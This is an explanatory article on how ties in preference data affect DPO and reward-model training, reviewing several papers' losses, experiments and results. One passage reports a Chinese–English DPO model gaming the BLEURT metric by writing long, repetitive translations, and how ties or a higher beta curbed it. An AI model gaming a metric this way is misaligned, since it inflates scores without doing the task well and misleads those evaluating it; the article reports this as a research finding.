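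Clear pairs reach such margins fairly easily because their labels mostly reflect the same standards for a good answer, so what the model learns from one pair helps with the next. Labels on tied pairs follow no such pattern, so their margins stay near zero and their push stays near full strength. If half the pairs are ties, and the clear pairs have reached a margin of 2 while the ties are still at zero, the ties supply about four-fifths of the total push, and that push has no consistent direction.

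If the data included every tied pair twice, once with each answer as the winner, the effects of the two copies would cancel at a margin of zero and pull the margin back whenever it drifted. More generally, DPO's ideal margin is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first answer, as with Bradley–Terry scores. It is zero when judges split evenly and 1.10 when three-quarters of them prefer the first answer. But a training set usually has only one verdict per pair, and to fit that verdict on a tied pair, the model must memorize the pair or rely on some accidental difference between the answers.

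Close pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, in which training makes both answers less probable. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the preferred answer's term and the rejected answer's, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Similar answers share much of their wording, which makes it hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's. For Llama 3, Meta added a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, partly to prevent this.

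Pang and colleagues tested how much close pairs matter by splitting UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and drawing 5,000 pairs from each. They trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with ordinary DPO and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate fell as the gap narrowed. Since the samples were the same size, the amount of data doesn't explain the drop.

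### DPO with and without ties

That experiment compares easy pairs with hard ones, but a developer usually has both and must decide whether to keep the hard ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this choice on translation and summarization. They had no human tie labels, so they had to construct the ties.

For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, which were scored with BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions became the clear pair. The two versions with the closest scores, provided they weren't identical, became the tied pair, and the one with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. This gave roughly 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English, half of them ties.

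For summarization they used TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries in which every pair already has a winner. They trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, then labeled the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, into ties.

Using a model's own margins to find ties is slightly circular, so Chen, Yang and colleagues checked this method by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair. The model trained on the swapped labels beat human-written summaries 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the model trained on the original labels. This suggests that the labels on tied pairs carried little information.

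They then trained ordinary DPO models on the clear pairs alone and on the clear and tied pairs together, at many values of $\beta$. For each model they measured quality and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is zero if training changed nothing and grows as the model's answers move away from the reference policy's. These are the summarization results for the values of $\beta$ that both sets of runs share. The win rates are against 256 human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model.

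| $\beta$ | Clear pairs only: KL | Clear pairs only: win rate | With ties: KL | With ties: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 97.0 | 67.9% | 87.7 | 63.7% |
| 0.05 | 60.3 | 70.3% | 35.4 | 63.3% |
| 0.1 | 26.8 | 62.5% | 17.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 63.7% | 4.5 | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 59.0% | 7.6 | 57.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 57.8% | 2.9 | 55.9% |

Training on clear pairs alone won in all six rows. Training with ties usually kept the model closer to the reference policy, so part of the gap could come from training having less effect. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because at a KL divergence of 10, the model trained on clear pairs won 63.7% of the time, while the models trained with ties won about 57% at both 7.6 and 17.2. Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern at nearly every distance from the reference policy, in all three tasks.

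The losses from including ties are small compared with DPO's overall gains. In summarization, the starting model scored 37.5%, the best run with ties 69.5%, and the best without them 71.5%, a difference of five summaries out of 256 between the two runs. In Chinese–English translation, the starting model scored 61.6 on BLEURT, the best run with ties 66.6, and the best sound run without them 67.1. For French to English, the best scores were 76.4 with ties and 76.5 without. Chen, Yang and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so no single row of the table deserves much weight, but the consistency across rows is more persuasive.

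Their training curves fit the explanation above of why ties interfere. In one Chinese–English run, the margins on clear pairs grew much less when ties were included, and the margins on the ties hardly changed. The push stayed strong throughout as the optimization kept searching for an improvement. Without the ties, the push weakened and leveled off after about 500 batches.

### What a model does with ties it never saw

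The same experiments support keeping ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues built 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs from another set of Chinese sentences and measured the reward margins their trained models gave each pair. A good model should give tied pairs margins near zero.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave the tied pairs a mean margin of only 0.7. But the standard deviation was 13.2, so the average hides very large margins in both directions. A margin of 13 corresponds to odds of more than 400,000 to 1 that one translation is better. When Chen, Yang and colleagues plotted the implied probabilities, most were close to 0 or 1. The model therefore strongly favored one translation in most tied pairs, even though the two were almost equally good, and which one it favored was close to arbitrary.

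The size of a margin is therefore weak evidence of whether a real difference exists. On clear pairs, the same model's margins averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 12.0, about the same spread as on the ties. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO training cut the standard deviation on tied pairs from 13.2 to 4.8 and moved most of the implied probabilities toward one half.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also used the margins to label pairs as ties or wins. Their rule, based on the Rao–Kupper model, in effect labels a pair a tie when its margin is within about 0.85 of zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rule identified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the ties for the model trained on clear pairs, compared with 72.0% and 62.1% for the model trained on both. Training on both gave higher overall accuracy (67.0% against 60.1%), although the rule missed more of the clear pairs because all the margins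 were smaller.

The figure of 13.2 comes from an extreme run. At $\beta = 0.1$, the Chinese–English model trained on clear pairs learned to game BLEURT by writing long, repetitive translations, about three times the proper length. BLEURT rose to 67.7, the highest score in the experiment, while BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases, fell from 17.6 to 7.2. This failure might well have affected how the model handled ties, but the problem also appears in runs without it. At $\beta = 1$, where translations were of normal length, the standard deviation on ties was 7.9 when the training data excluded ties and 2.7 when it included them.

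Ties also helped prevent the gaming. With them in the data, the Chinese–English model at $\beta = 0.1$ wrote translations of nearly normal length and kept its BLEU score at 20.3. In French to English at the same setting, translations were 40% too long without ties and the right length with them. Ties presumably help because training on one penalizes the model for moving the ratio of the two answers' probabilities away from the reference policy's ratio. But a developer can get much the same protection by raising $\beta$, which reduced quality less than adding ties did in these experiments.

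Discarding ties probably also changes the mix of prompts in the training data. If draws cluster on easy prompts, as Tang and colleagues found on the Arena, a training set of only decisive votes contains fewer of the simple questions people often ask.

Discarding ties wastes money when people did the judging, because a human comparison costs the same whether or not the annotator calls the answers equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues call discarding these judgments wasteful and instead give DPO a separate tie outcome. By contrast, comparing 32 sampled translations by machine gives 496 possible pairs per sentence, and discarding nearly all of them wastes very little money.

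### Does filtering help?

Published tests have produced conflicting results. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, removing pairs whose labels didn't match a reward model's scores improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence for removing mislabeled pairs but weaker evidence for removing ties, since the filter would have kept about half of them.

Filters that target hard pairs have had less consistent results. The best known is Selective DPO, which uses the DPO loss of a separately trained model to estimate each pair's difficulty, then drops the most difficult pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which proposes an alternative, reports that earlier filters hadn't shown sufficiently robust improvements. Pang and colleagues compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO and with their own method, MixDPO,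 which uses the close pairs differently.

MixDPO first trains with ordinary DPO on pairs with a clear score gap. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the pairs with a gap below 0.5, training the model to imitate only the preferred answer from each. UltraFeedback has 7,387 such pairs. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest score difference in the data, so most of these pairs are probably exact ties.

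The table shows each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The rates are low because the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is much stronger than these models.

| Starting model and data | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
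| Llama 3 8B, a set of 7,000 pairs | 2.9% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.5% | 3.3% | 29.5% |

Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO in only two of the five rows. Its collapse in the last row looks more like a failed training run than an effect of dropping hard pairs. Without the length adjustment it did better, winning three rows, and in the first its win rate was 30.4% against 16.8% for ordinary DPO.

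MixDPO came first in every row, but on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it won 16.6% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B, while ordinary DPO won 20.4%. It is also sensitive to the cutoff. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1.0, the AlpacaEval win rate in the first row fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, almost where the model had started. At that cutoff, half the dataset was used for imitation. Pairs with a modest gap evidently help in DPO, which is a reason to be wary of recipes that keep only pairs with large gaps.

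In the most relevant comparison, Pang and colleagues kept the first stage fixed and varied only how they handled the close pairs. They continued with DPO on them, discarded them, or used their preferred answers as examples. Using the preferred answers as examples gave a clearly better length-adjusted win rate than discarding the pairs, while the unadjusted win rate changed little.

Imitation suits ties between good answers because either answer is a fine example even if the label is wrong, whereas DPO would train the model to make one of them less likely. It would teach the model to write a bad answer if both were bad. The gain may come only from the extra supervised training, in which case any collection of good answers would have helped as much.

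*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods, which keep close pairs in DPO but reduce their influence. ODPO requires a larger reward margin for pairs with a larger difference in quality, so the rewards for a near-tie need to differ only slightly. Ada-DPO gives ambiguous pairs less weight, and Curri-DPO trains on the pairs with the widest gaps first, then on those with narrower ones. These methods still require a winner for each pair, so an exact tie must either get an arbitrary winner or stay out of the data.

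## What does a reward model learn from half-wins or forced choices?

If the loss counts a tie as half a win for each answer, it trains the reward model to give the two answers closer scores. Forcing the judge to pick one has the same effect on average if the judge picks at random, but it adds noise. Whether the resulting reward margins are the right size depends on how people choose between close answers, and researchers make different assumptions about that.

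### Where the half-label comes from

Researchers have trained reward models on half-labels since at least 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Viewers could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. A preferred clip got a weight of 1 and the other got 0, while equally good clips got one half each. The researchers left out pairs that viewers couldn't compare.

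Write $m$ for the reward margin between the two clips and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for their weights. The loss is

$$L = -\mu_1 \log \sigma(m) - \mu_2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

With weights of 1 and 0, this is the ordinary reward-model loss.

In some experiments, a program replaced the viewer and chose whichever clip scored more points. Points are rare in some Atari games, so both clips often scored zero and the program recorded a tie. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that these ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that ties still provide the reward model with a good deal of information as long as they aren't too common.

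OpenAI carried the rule over to language models in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Contractors compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. For training, *WebGPT* merged "much better" with "better" and gave each tie a soft label (a training target between 0 and 1) of 50%. The training set held around 16,000 comparisons, each of which took about ten minutes because contractors also checked every claim against its references.

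### How the half-label moves the margin

For a tied pair, the loss and its slope are

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{tie}}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When a tie counts as half a win for each response, the slope of the loss is zero only when the two scores are equal. The slope is 0.38 at a margin of 2 and −0.38 at a margin of −2, so training pushes the scores together equally hard in both cases. Training on a decisive pair would still push equal scores apart.

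The loss on a tied pair never falls below 0.69, even for a perfect reward model. Adding ties can therefore raise the average training loss while improving the model, so developers can't use average loss to compare datasets with different tie rates.

For any label $q$, including the half-label, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss stops pushing $m$ up or down when the predicted chance of a win equals the label.

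Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted chance of a win between 5% and 95%, so the pull towards equal scores on a tied pair fades when the margin between them is very large. Without this assumption, the pull approaches one half as the margin grows.

### A coin flip in place of a half-label

If the judge must name a winner and flips a coin, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ half the time and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ the other half, so its average is exactly the half-label loss. But each flip trains the model as if the randomly chosen response had won outright.

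If 100 tied pairs each have one longer answer, half-labels give the reward model no reason to prefer either length. Coin flips would typically split the wins about 55 to 45, and the model would learn a margin of 0.20 in favor of either long or short answers. With 10,000 such pairs, the typical split is 5,050 to 4,950 and the margin is only 0.02, so the noise matters most for features that few pairs share.

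Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. Under that assumption, the expected loss is the same for any labeling scale. But a finer scale never has a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise, than a scale with only wins and losses. The proof also covers DPO, whose loss has the same form, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

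To measure it, Liu, Pan and colleagues used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to assign each of 80,000 preference pairs a probability that the first answer is better. They turned those probabilities into coarser and finer labels and trained two small reward models on each version. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test set, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
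|---|---|---|
| Win or loss, drawn at random from the probability | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The probability itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie label gained about 3.5 points, most of the gain available from using the exact probabilities. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the labels made less than a point of difference. The labels came from a program that follows the crowd assumption exactly, so the experiment measures only how much the noise hurts, not whether human annotators follow the assumption.

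### How many ties are too many?

Liu, Pan and colleagues then fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. The loss in this table measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from those of the 27-billion-parameter model, so lower is better.

| Share of ties | Llama: loss | Llama: RewardBench | Gemma: loss | Gemma: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
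| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Training on ties improved the size of the margins far more than accuracy. Without ties, Gemma's loss was 6.48, which means it often predicted a nearly certain winner in pairs that the larger model rated as close. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while Gemma's RewardBench accuracy rose by less than two points and Llama's hardly changed. Steady accuracy is a fairly good result because each tie replaced a decisive pair. A developer who discarded the ties would have had fewer pairs to train on.

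The reward model failed when trained only on ties. A loss of 0.69 is what a model gets by giving every answer the same score, which matches every half-label perfectly. This fits the footnote by Christiano and colleagues, though the failure seems to appear only when the share of ties is somewhere above 75%.

### Labels with more than one grade

A half-label can be one grade on a finer scale. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer, so that the number can be used directly in the loss.

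*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models built on Llama 3.3 70B and trained on human comparisons with a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the annotators' preference. A slight preference therefore affects the model less than a strong one, but it always favors a wider gap between the two responses' scores, whereas a soft label of 0.75 stops doing so once the model gives the preferred response a 75% chance of winning. A tie has a strength of zero, so the scaled loss would ignore it.

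### How far off are the margins?

Liu, Pan and colleagues assume in their proofs that the average label is right. Two other theorems, based on a different account of how people judge, imply that half-wins make margins too small.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which every pair of answers has a winner. Some of the winners look arbitrary. In one pair, the user asks for help with a running routine. The preferred answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they want. The ten reward models from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gave this pair an average margin of 0.003.

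Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model. If the dataset doesn't allow ties, they assume, annotators pick a winner at random whenever they would have called one. The chance that the first answer gets the "winner" label is then

$$q = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

Their Theorem 4.2 states that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and perfect training learns the margin $\hat{m}$ for which $\sigma(\hat{m}) = q$. This follows because the likelihood is highest when the predicted frequencies match the real ones. Theorem 4.3 compares $\hat{m}$ with the true margin $m^*$. The ties cancel when the chance of a loss is subtracted from the chance of a win, which leaves

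$$\sigma(\hat{m}) - \sigma(-\hat{m}) = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

Putting in the Rao–Kupper chances, with tie parameter $\theta$, and solving for the learned margin gives

$$\hat{m} = m^* + \log\frac{2\theta + (1 + \theta^2)e^{-m^*}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-m^*}}$$

The logarithm is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to $m^*$, so it pulls the learned margin toward zero. The size of the bias never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 when $\theta$ is 3 and 0.96 when $\theta$ is 5. Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that this is large, because 83.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs have average margins between −0.6 and 2.94.

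Suppose the true margin is 1 and $\theta$ is 3, the value at which equally good answers tie half the time. The Rao–Kupper model gives probabilities of 0.475 for a win, 0.109 for a loss and 0.415 for a tie. If ties count as half-wins, $q = 0.683$ and the reward model learns a margin of 0.77, which is about a quarter too low. If ties are discarded, the odds are 0.475 to 0.109 and it learns a margin of 1.47, which is almost half too high.

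The errors change if people follow Davidson's model instead. With a tie parameter of 2, equally good answers again tie half the time, but discarding the ties gives exactly the true margin, while counting them as half-wins gives half of it. If people follow the crowd assumption, half-wins are exactly right. In the version that Liu, Pan and colleagues used to make their labels, a pair with a true margin of 1 receives only wins and ties, so if the ties were discarded, the better answer would win every time and the estimated margin would have no upper limit.

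| How people decide, at a true margin of 1 | Win | Loss | Tie | Half-wins teach | Discarding teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, parameter 3 | 0.475 | 0.109 | 0.415 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson, parameter 2 | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.470 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Crowd assumption | 0.462 | 0 | 0.538 | 1.00 | no limit |

In these examples, half-wins therefore give a margin that is correct or too small, and discarding ties gives one that is correct or too large. Nobody can observe a true margin, so the choice between the rows has to depend on how well each model predicts votes.

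### Does the bias matter?

Under the assumptions of Liu, Ge and Zhu, a learned margin of 0.77 correctly predicts that the first answer will win 68% of forced choices. It is too small only as an estimate of the reward difference that produced the votes.

A margin that is too small by a constant factor does little harm when training a language model. In the standard setup, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If half-wins cut every reward in half, as in the Davidson row, halving $\beta$ gives the same policy as before.

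Half-wins shrink small margins proportionally more than large ones under the Rao–Kupper model. With $\theta$ at 3, a true margin of 0.5 becomes 0.38 and a margin of 4 becomes 3.51, so the larger is 9.3 times the smaller instead of 8 times. Discarding the ties inflates the margins to 0.75 and 5.05, a ratio of 6.8. These distortions are probably small compared with the other errors in a reward model.

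Annotators who are forced to choose may not choose at random. A Rao–Kupper judge calls a tie when the estimated difference falls below the threshold. If forced to choose, that judge might well pick whichever answer seemed slightly better. The chance of picking the first answer would then be $\sigma(m^*)$, the Bradley–Terry formula, and the bias would disappear. Forced choice would also be better than the half-label, because it would record a weak preference that a tie hides.

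Judges may also break ties by habit. Suppose they pick the longer answer in 70% of ties, and equally good answers tie half the time. The longer answer then wins 60% of the forced choices, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.41 in favor of length. More data would not remove this error. A developer could check for it by collecting votes on the same pairs with and without a tie option. If an answer's share of forced choices doesn't match its share of wins plus half the share of ties, the judges aren't breaking ties at random.

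### Correcting for forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction for datasets that have only forced choices. At each training step, they treat the reward model's current margin as the shrunken value $\hat{m}$ and solve the bias formula for the $m^*$ that would have produced it. There is always exactly one such $m^*$, because $\hat{m}$ always increases with $m^*$. They then use the bias at that $m^*$ to adjust the margin in the loss. The method needs no tie labels, but the developer has to choose $\theta$.

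To undo the shrinkage when $\theta$ is 3, a model's margin of 1 should be treated as 0.77 when it is compared with the labels, since forced choices would show 0.77 if the model were right. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe subtracting the bias, which is negative for a positive margin, so the margin in the loss gets larger. Taken literally, their recipe shrinks the learned margin a second time, and a true margin of 1 ends up at 0.58. They also call the method a variant of ODPO, which demands a larger margin from the model, but that would require adding the bias. The published account leaves it unclear which version they ran.

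Their tests used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, and measured how often it gave the higher reward to the preferred answer in HH-RLHF test pairs.

| Tie parameter $\theta$ | 1 (ordinary DPO) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.533 | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.596 |

The gain from 0.533 to 0.604 is seven percentage points, but 0.533 is barely better than guessing. All four figures match whole multiples of 1/240 to the four decimals that Liu, Ge and Zhu report, so the test may have used only 240 pairs. In that case, the gain amounts to 17 more correct answers, a difference that chance could produce.

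The bias can't explain the gain either. With either sign, the correction changes the size of a margin but never its direction, so it can't change which answer an ideally trained model prefers. It does change how strongly training updates the model. At small margins, a $\theta$ of 5 has nearly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.56, or by 1.8 with the other sign. Liu, Ge and Zhu kept $\beta$ fixed, so ordinary DPO with a different $\beta$ might have done as well.

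They then trained Pythia-2.8B using only the best value of $\theta$. Two judge models compared its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model. The corrected model won 55.8% of comparisons according to Llama 3 70B and 53.7% according to Qwen2 72B. The judges could also answer "Neither" or "Both", and they sometimes refused to assess offensive content. The win rates exclude all these cases, so they don't show how often the judges could tell the two models apart.

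### Training on ties that a model labeled

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no ties labeled by people, so they asked the same two models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama found 847 ties (0.5%) and Qwen found 3,553 (2.2%). People call ties far more often on Arena, in about a fifth of votes. Either the judge models were biased against calling ties, or they applied a very strict standard of equality.

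So few ties would hardly affect training on the whole dataset. Liu, Ge and Zhu therefore built smaller training sets with different shares of ties and trained two models on each, one with ordinary DPO and one with TDPO, their version of DPO whose loss includes the Rao–Kupper probability of a tie. Llama labeled the ties and Qwen judged the results, and the two also swapped roles. TDPO's win rate rose with the share of ties. With Llama labeling, it stayed above 50% once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. With Qwen labeling, TDPO did slightly worse.

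TDPO's win rate against ordinary DPO was clearly above 50% when every pair was a tie, which Liu, Ge and Zhu take as evidence that learning from ties improves the reward model. There is a simpler explanation. The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, and every margin is zero when DPO training starts, so training TDPO only on ties should leave the model almost unchanged. Ordinary DPO presumably trained on the original winners of those same pairs, which are close to arbitrary. The comparison would then show that training on arbitrary winners is worse than not training at all, which is also an argument for discarding ties.

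### Reward models trained on human ties

Better evidence comes from video generation, where researchers have collected many human tie labels. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos. The annotators chose a winner or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt.

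Liu, Liu and colleagues trained two reward models with the same settings except for the loss, using ordinary Bradley–Terry for one and Rao–Kupper for the other. On held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gave many tied video pairs sizeable margins, so they looked like clear wins. The Rao–Kupper model kept the margins of most ties near zero and still gave decisive pairs large margins. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, also uses the Rao–Kupper loss.

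Both papers set $\theta$ to 5, the value that worked best for Liu, Ge and Zhu, which implies that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. A developer with human tie labels could estimate $\theta$ from the data instead. The published comparison also doesn't show whether the extra parameter was worth having, because it includes no reward model trained with half-labels, which would also pull the score differences of tied pairs towards zero. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that it isn't worth having, because a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences and need not predict how often they declare a tie, and because a five-level scale would require two more parameters of the same kind.

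The video data also show a risk in treating equal scores as ties. The same annotators rated each video from 1 to 5, and they could often still pick the better of two videos with identical ratings. Giving such pairs a half-label would erase real preferences.

One part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) directly tests whether a reward model handles ties well, using prompts with several correct answers. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer "20 degrees" 3, the same answer with the formula 5, and the wrong answer "22 degrees" 2.5. It has ranked the answers correctly, but a language model trained on those scores would gain four times as much reward from adding the formula as from correcting the temperature.

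## How can direct preference optimization learn from ties?

DPO can learn from ties if its loss uses a preference model with a tie outcome. A tied pair then trains the language model to keep the odds between the two answers the same as before training. Three groups published versions of this idea in 2024. Their losses avoided most of the harm that ties cause in ordinary DPO, but did only slightly better than ordinary DPO with the ties discarded. Most of the ties in the tests came from automatic scores.

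### Replacing the Bradley–Terry model

In DPO, the reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derived this formula from the goal of raising the reward without moving far from the reference policy, and they made no assumption about how people vote. The Bradley–Terry model is used afterwards to convert the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one wins. The constant is the same for both answers and cancels, so any other model that depends only on this difference can replace Bradley–Terry.

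Chen, Yang and colleagues put the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models in its place and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. In both, the loss is $-\log P(\text{win})$ for a clear pair and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tied pair. Write $m$ for the reward margin, $\eta$ for the Rao–Kupper threshold and $\theta = e^{\eta}$. The DPO-RK losses are

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(m - \eta)$$

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(m - \eta) - \log\sigma(-m - \eta) - \log(\theta^2 - 1)$$

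With $\nu$ as Davidson's tie parameter, the DPO-D losses are

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-m} + \nu e^{-m/2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = L_{\text{win}} + \frac{m}{2} - \log\nu$$

The win losses fall as the margin grows. The tie losses are lowest at a margin of zero and rise equally on both sides, so the order of the two tied answers doesn't matter.

Chen, Yang and colleagues set the tie parameters by assuming that equally good answers tie half the time, which gives $\theta = 3$ (a threshold of 1.10) and $\nu = 2$. They didn't tune either value.

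A wrong tie parameter would distort the margins. Suppose 100 people judge the same two answers and split 40, 30 and 30, as in the earlier example. If the tie parameters are fitted to the votes, the best margins are 0.22 for Rao–Kupper and 0.29 for Davidson. If they are fixed at 3 and 2, the margins rise to 0.31 and 0.40. At those values, both models predict 50 ties between equal answers, so observing only 30 leads to a larger estimated margin.

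### How strongly a tie pulls

The slope of the tie loss gives the strength of the pull toward a margin of zero. Leaving out the factor $\beta$, which all the methods share, the slopes are

$$\text{DPO-RK: } \sigma(\eta + m) - \sigma(\eta - m), \qquad \text{half-label: } \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{DPO-D: } \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The half-label loss counts a tie as half a win for each answer. It comes from reward modeling and is applied here to the DPO margin. The DPO-D formula holds for $\nu = 2$.

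| Margin on a tied pair | DPO-RK | Half-label | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.231 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.668 | 0.381 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.942 | 0.482 | 0.381 |

If the label on the same pair happens to favor the answer already ahead by a margin of 1, ordinary DPO instead pushes the two answers further apart, with a strength of 0.269.

DPO-RK has the strongest pull because its tie loss is the sum of two win losses, one for each answer. A tie therefore counts as a full win for both answers, as it did in half of the Rao–Kupper calculation for two models. At large margins, its pull approaches 1, while the other two pulls approach one half.

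DPO-RK also pushes harder on clear pairs. At a margin of zero, its push is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO and DPO-D, because the Rao–Kupper model puts the chance of a win at only 25% there. At a margin of 2, the push is 0.29 for DPO-RK, 0.27 for DPO-D and 0.12 for ordinary DPO.

### DPO-D is half-wins in disguise

In the table, each DPO-D value equals the half-label value one row higher. This happens because when $\nu$ is 2, the expression inside Davidson's logarithm is a perfect square:

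$$1 + e^{-m} + 2e^{-m/2} = \left(1 + e^{-m/2}\right)^2$$

The chance of a win is therefore $\sigma(m/2)^2$ and the chance of a tie is $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$. These are the chances that Szczecinski and Djebbi found behind the half-win rule in chess, with the scores halved. The DPO-D losses become

$$L_{\text{win}} = 2\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{tie}} = 2\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\!\left(-\tfrac{m}{2}\right)\right] - \log 2$$

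The square brackets contain the ordinary DPO loss and the half-label loss, both at half the margin, and halving the margin is the same as halving $\beta$. The final $\log 2$ is a constant and doesn't affect training. DPO-D with $\nu = 2$ is therefore equivalent to ordinary DPO with half-labels on the ties, half the $\beta$ and twice the loss. Doubling the loss should matter little here, because RMSProp, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

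Chen, Yang and colleagues present DPO-D as a separate method and don't compare it with half-labels. But their results are in effect a test of half-labels in DPO, and a developer could reproduce them by entering each tie twice, once in each order, with weight one half. The equivalence would fail for any other value of $\nu$.

### Why ties act as a brake

Setting the margin of a tied pair to zero gives

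$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The tie loss is therefore lowest when the odds between the two answers match those in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the bare answer "20 degrees" three times as often as the answer with the formula. If a judge calls them a tie, training keeps the ratio at three to one. People often wrongly assume that a tie should make the two answers equally likely.

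At the start of training, every margin is zero, so ties have no effect until the clear pairs change the model. If the preferred answers in the clear pairs tend to be longer, for example, the model starts to favor length in general, and tied pairs with one long and one short answer acquire a margin. The tie loss then pushes that margin back toward zero, which counteracts the preference for length. In the translation experiments, the tie loss applies to half of the pairs.

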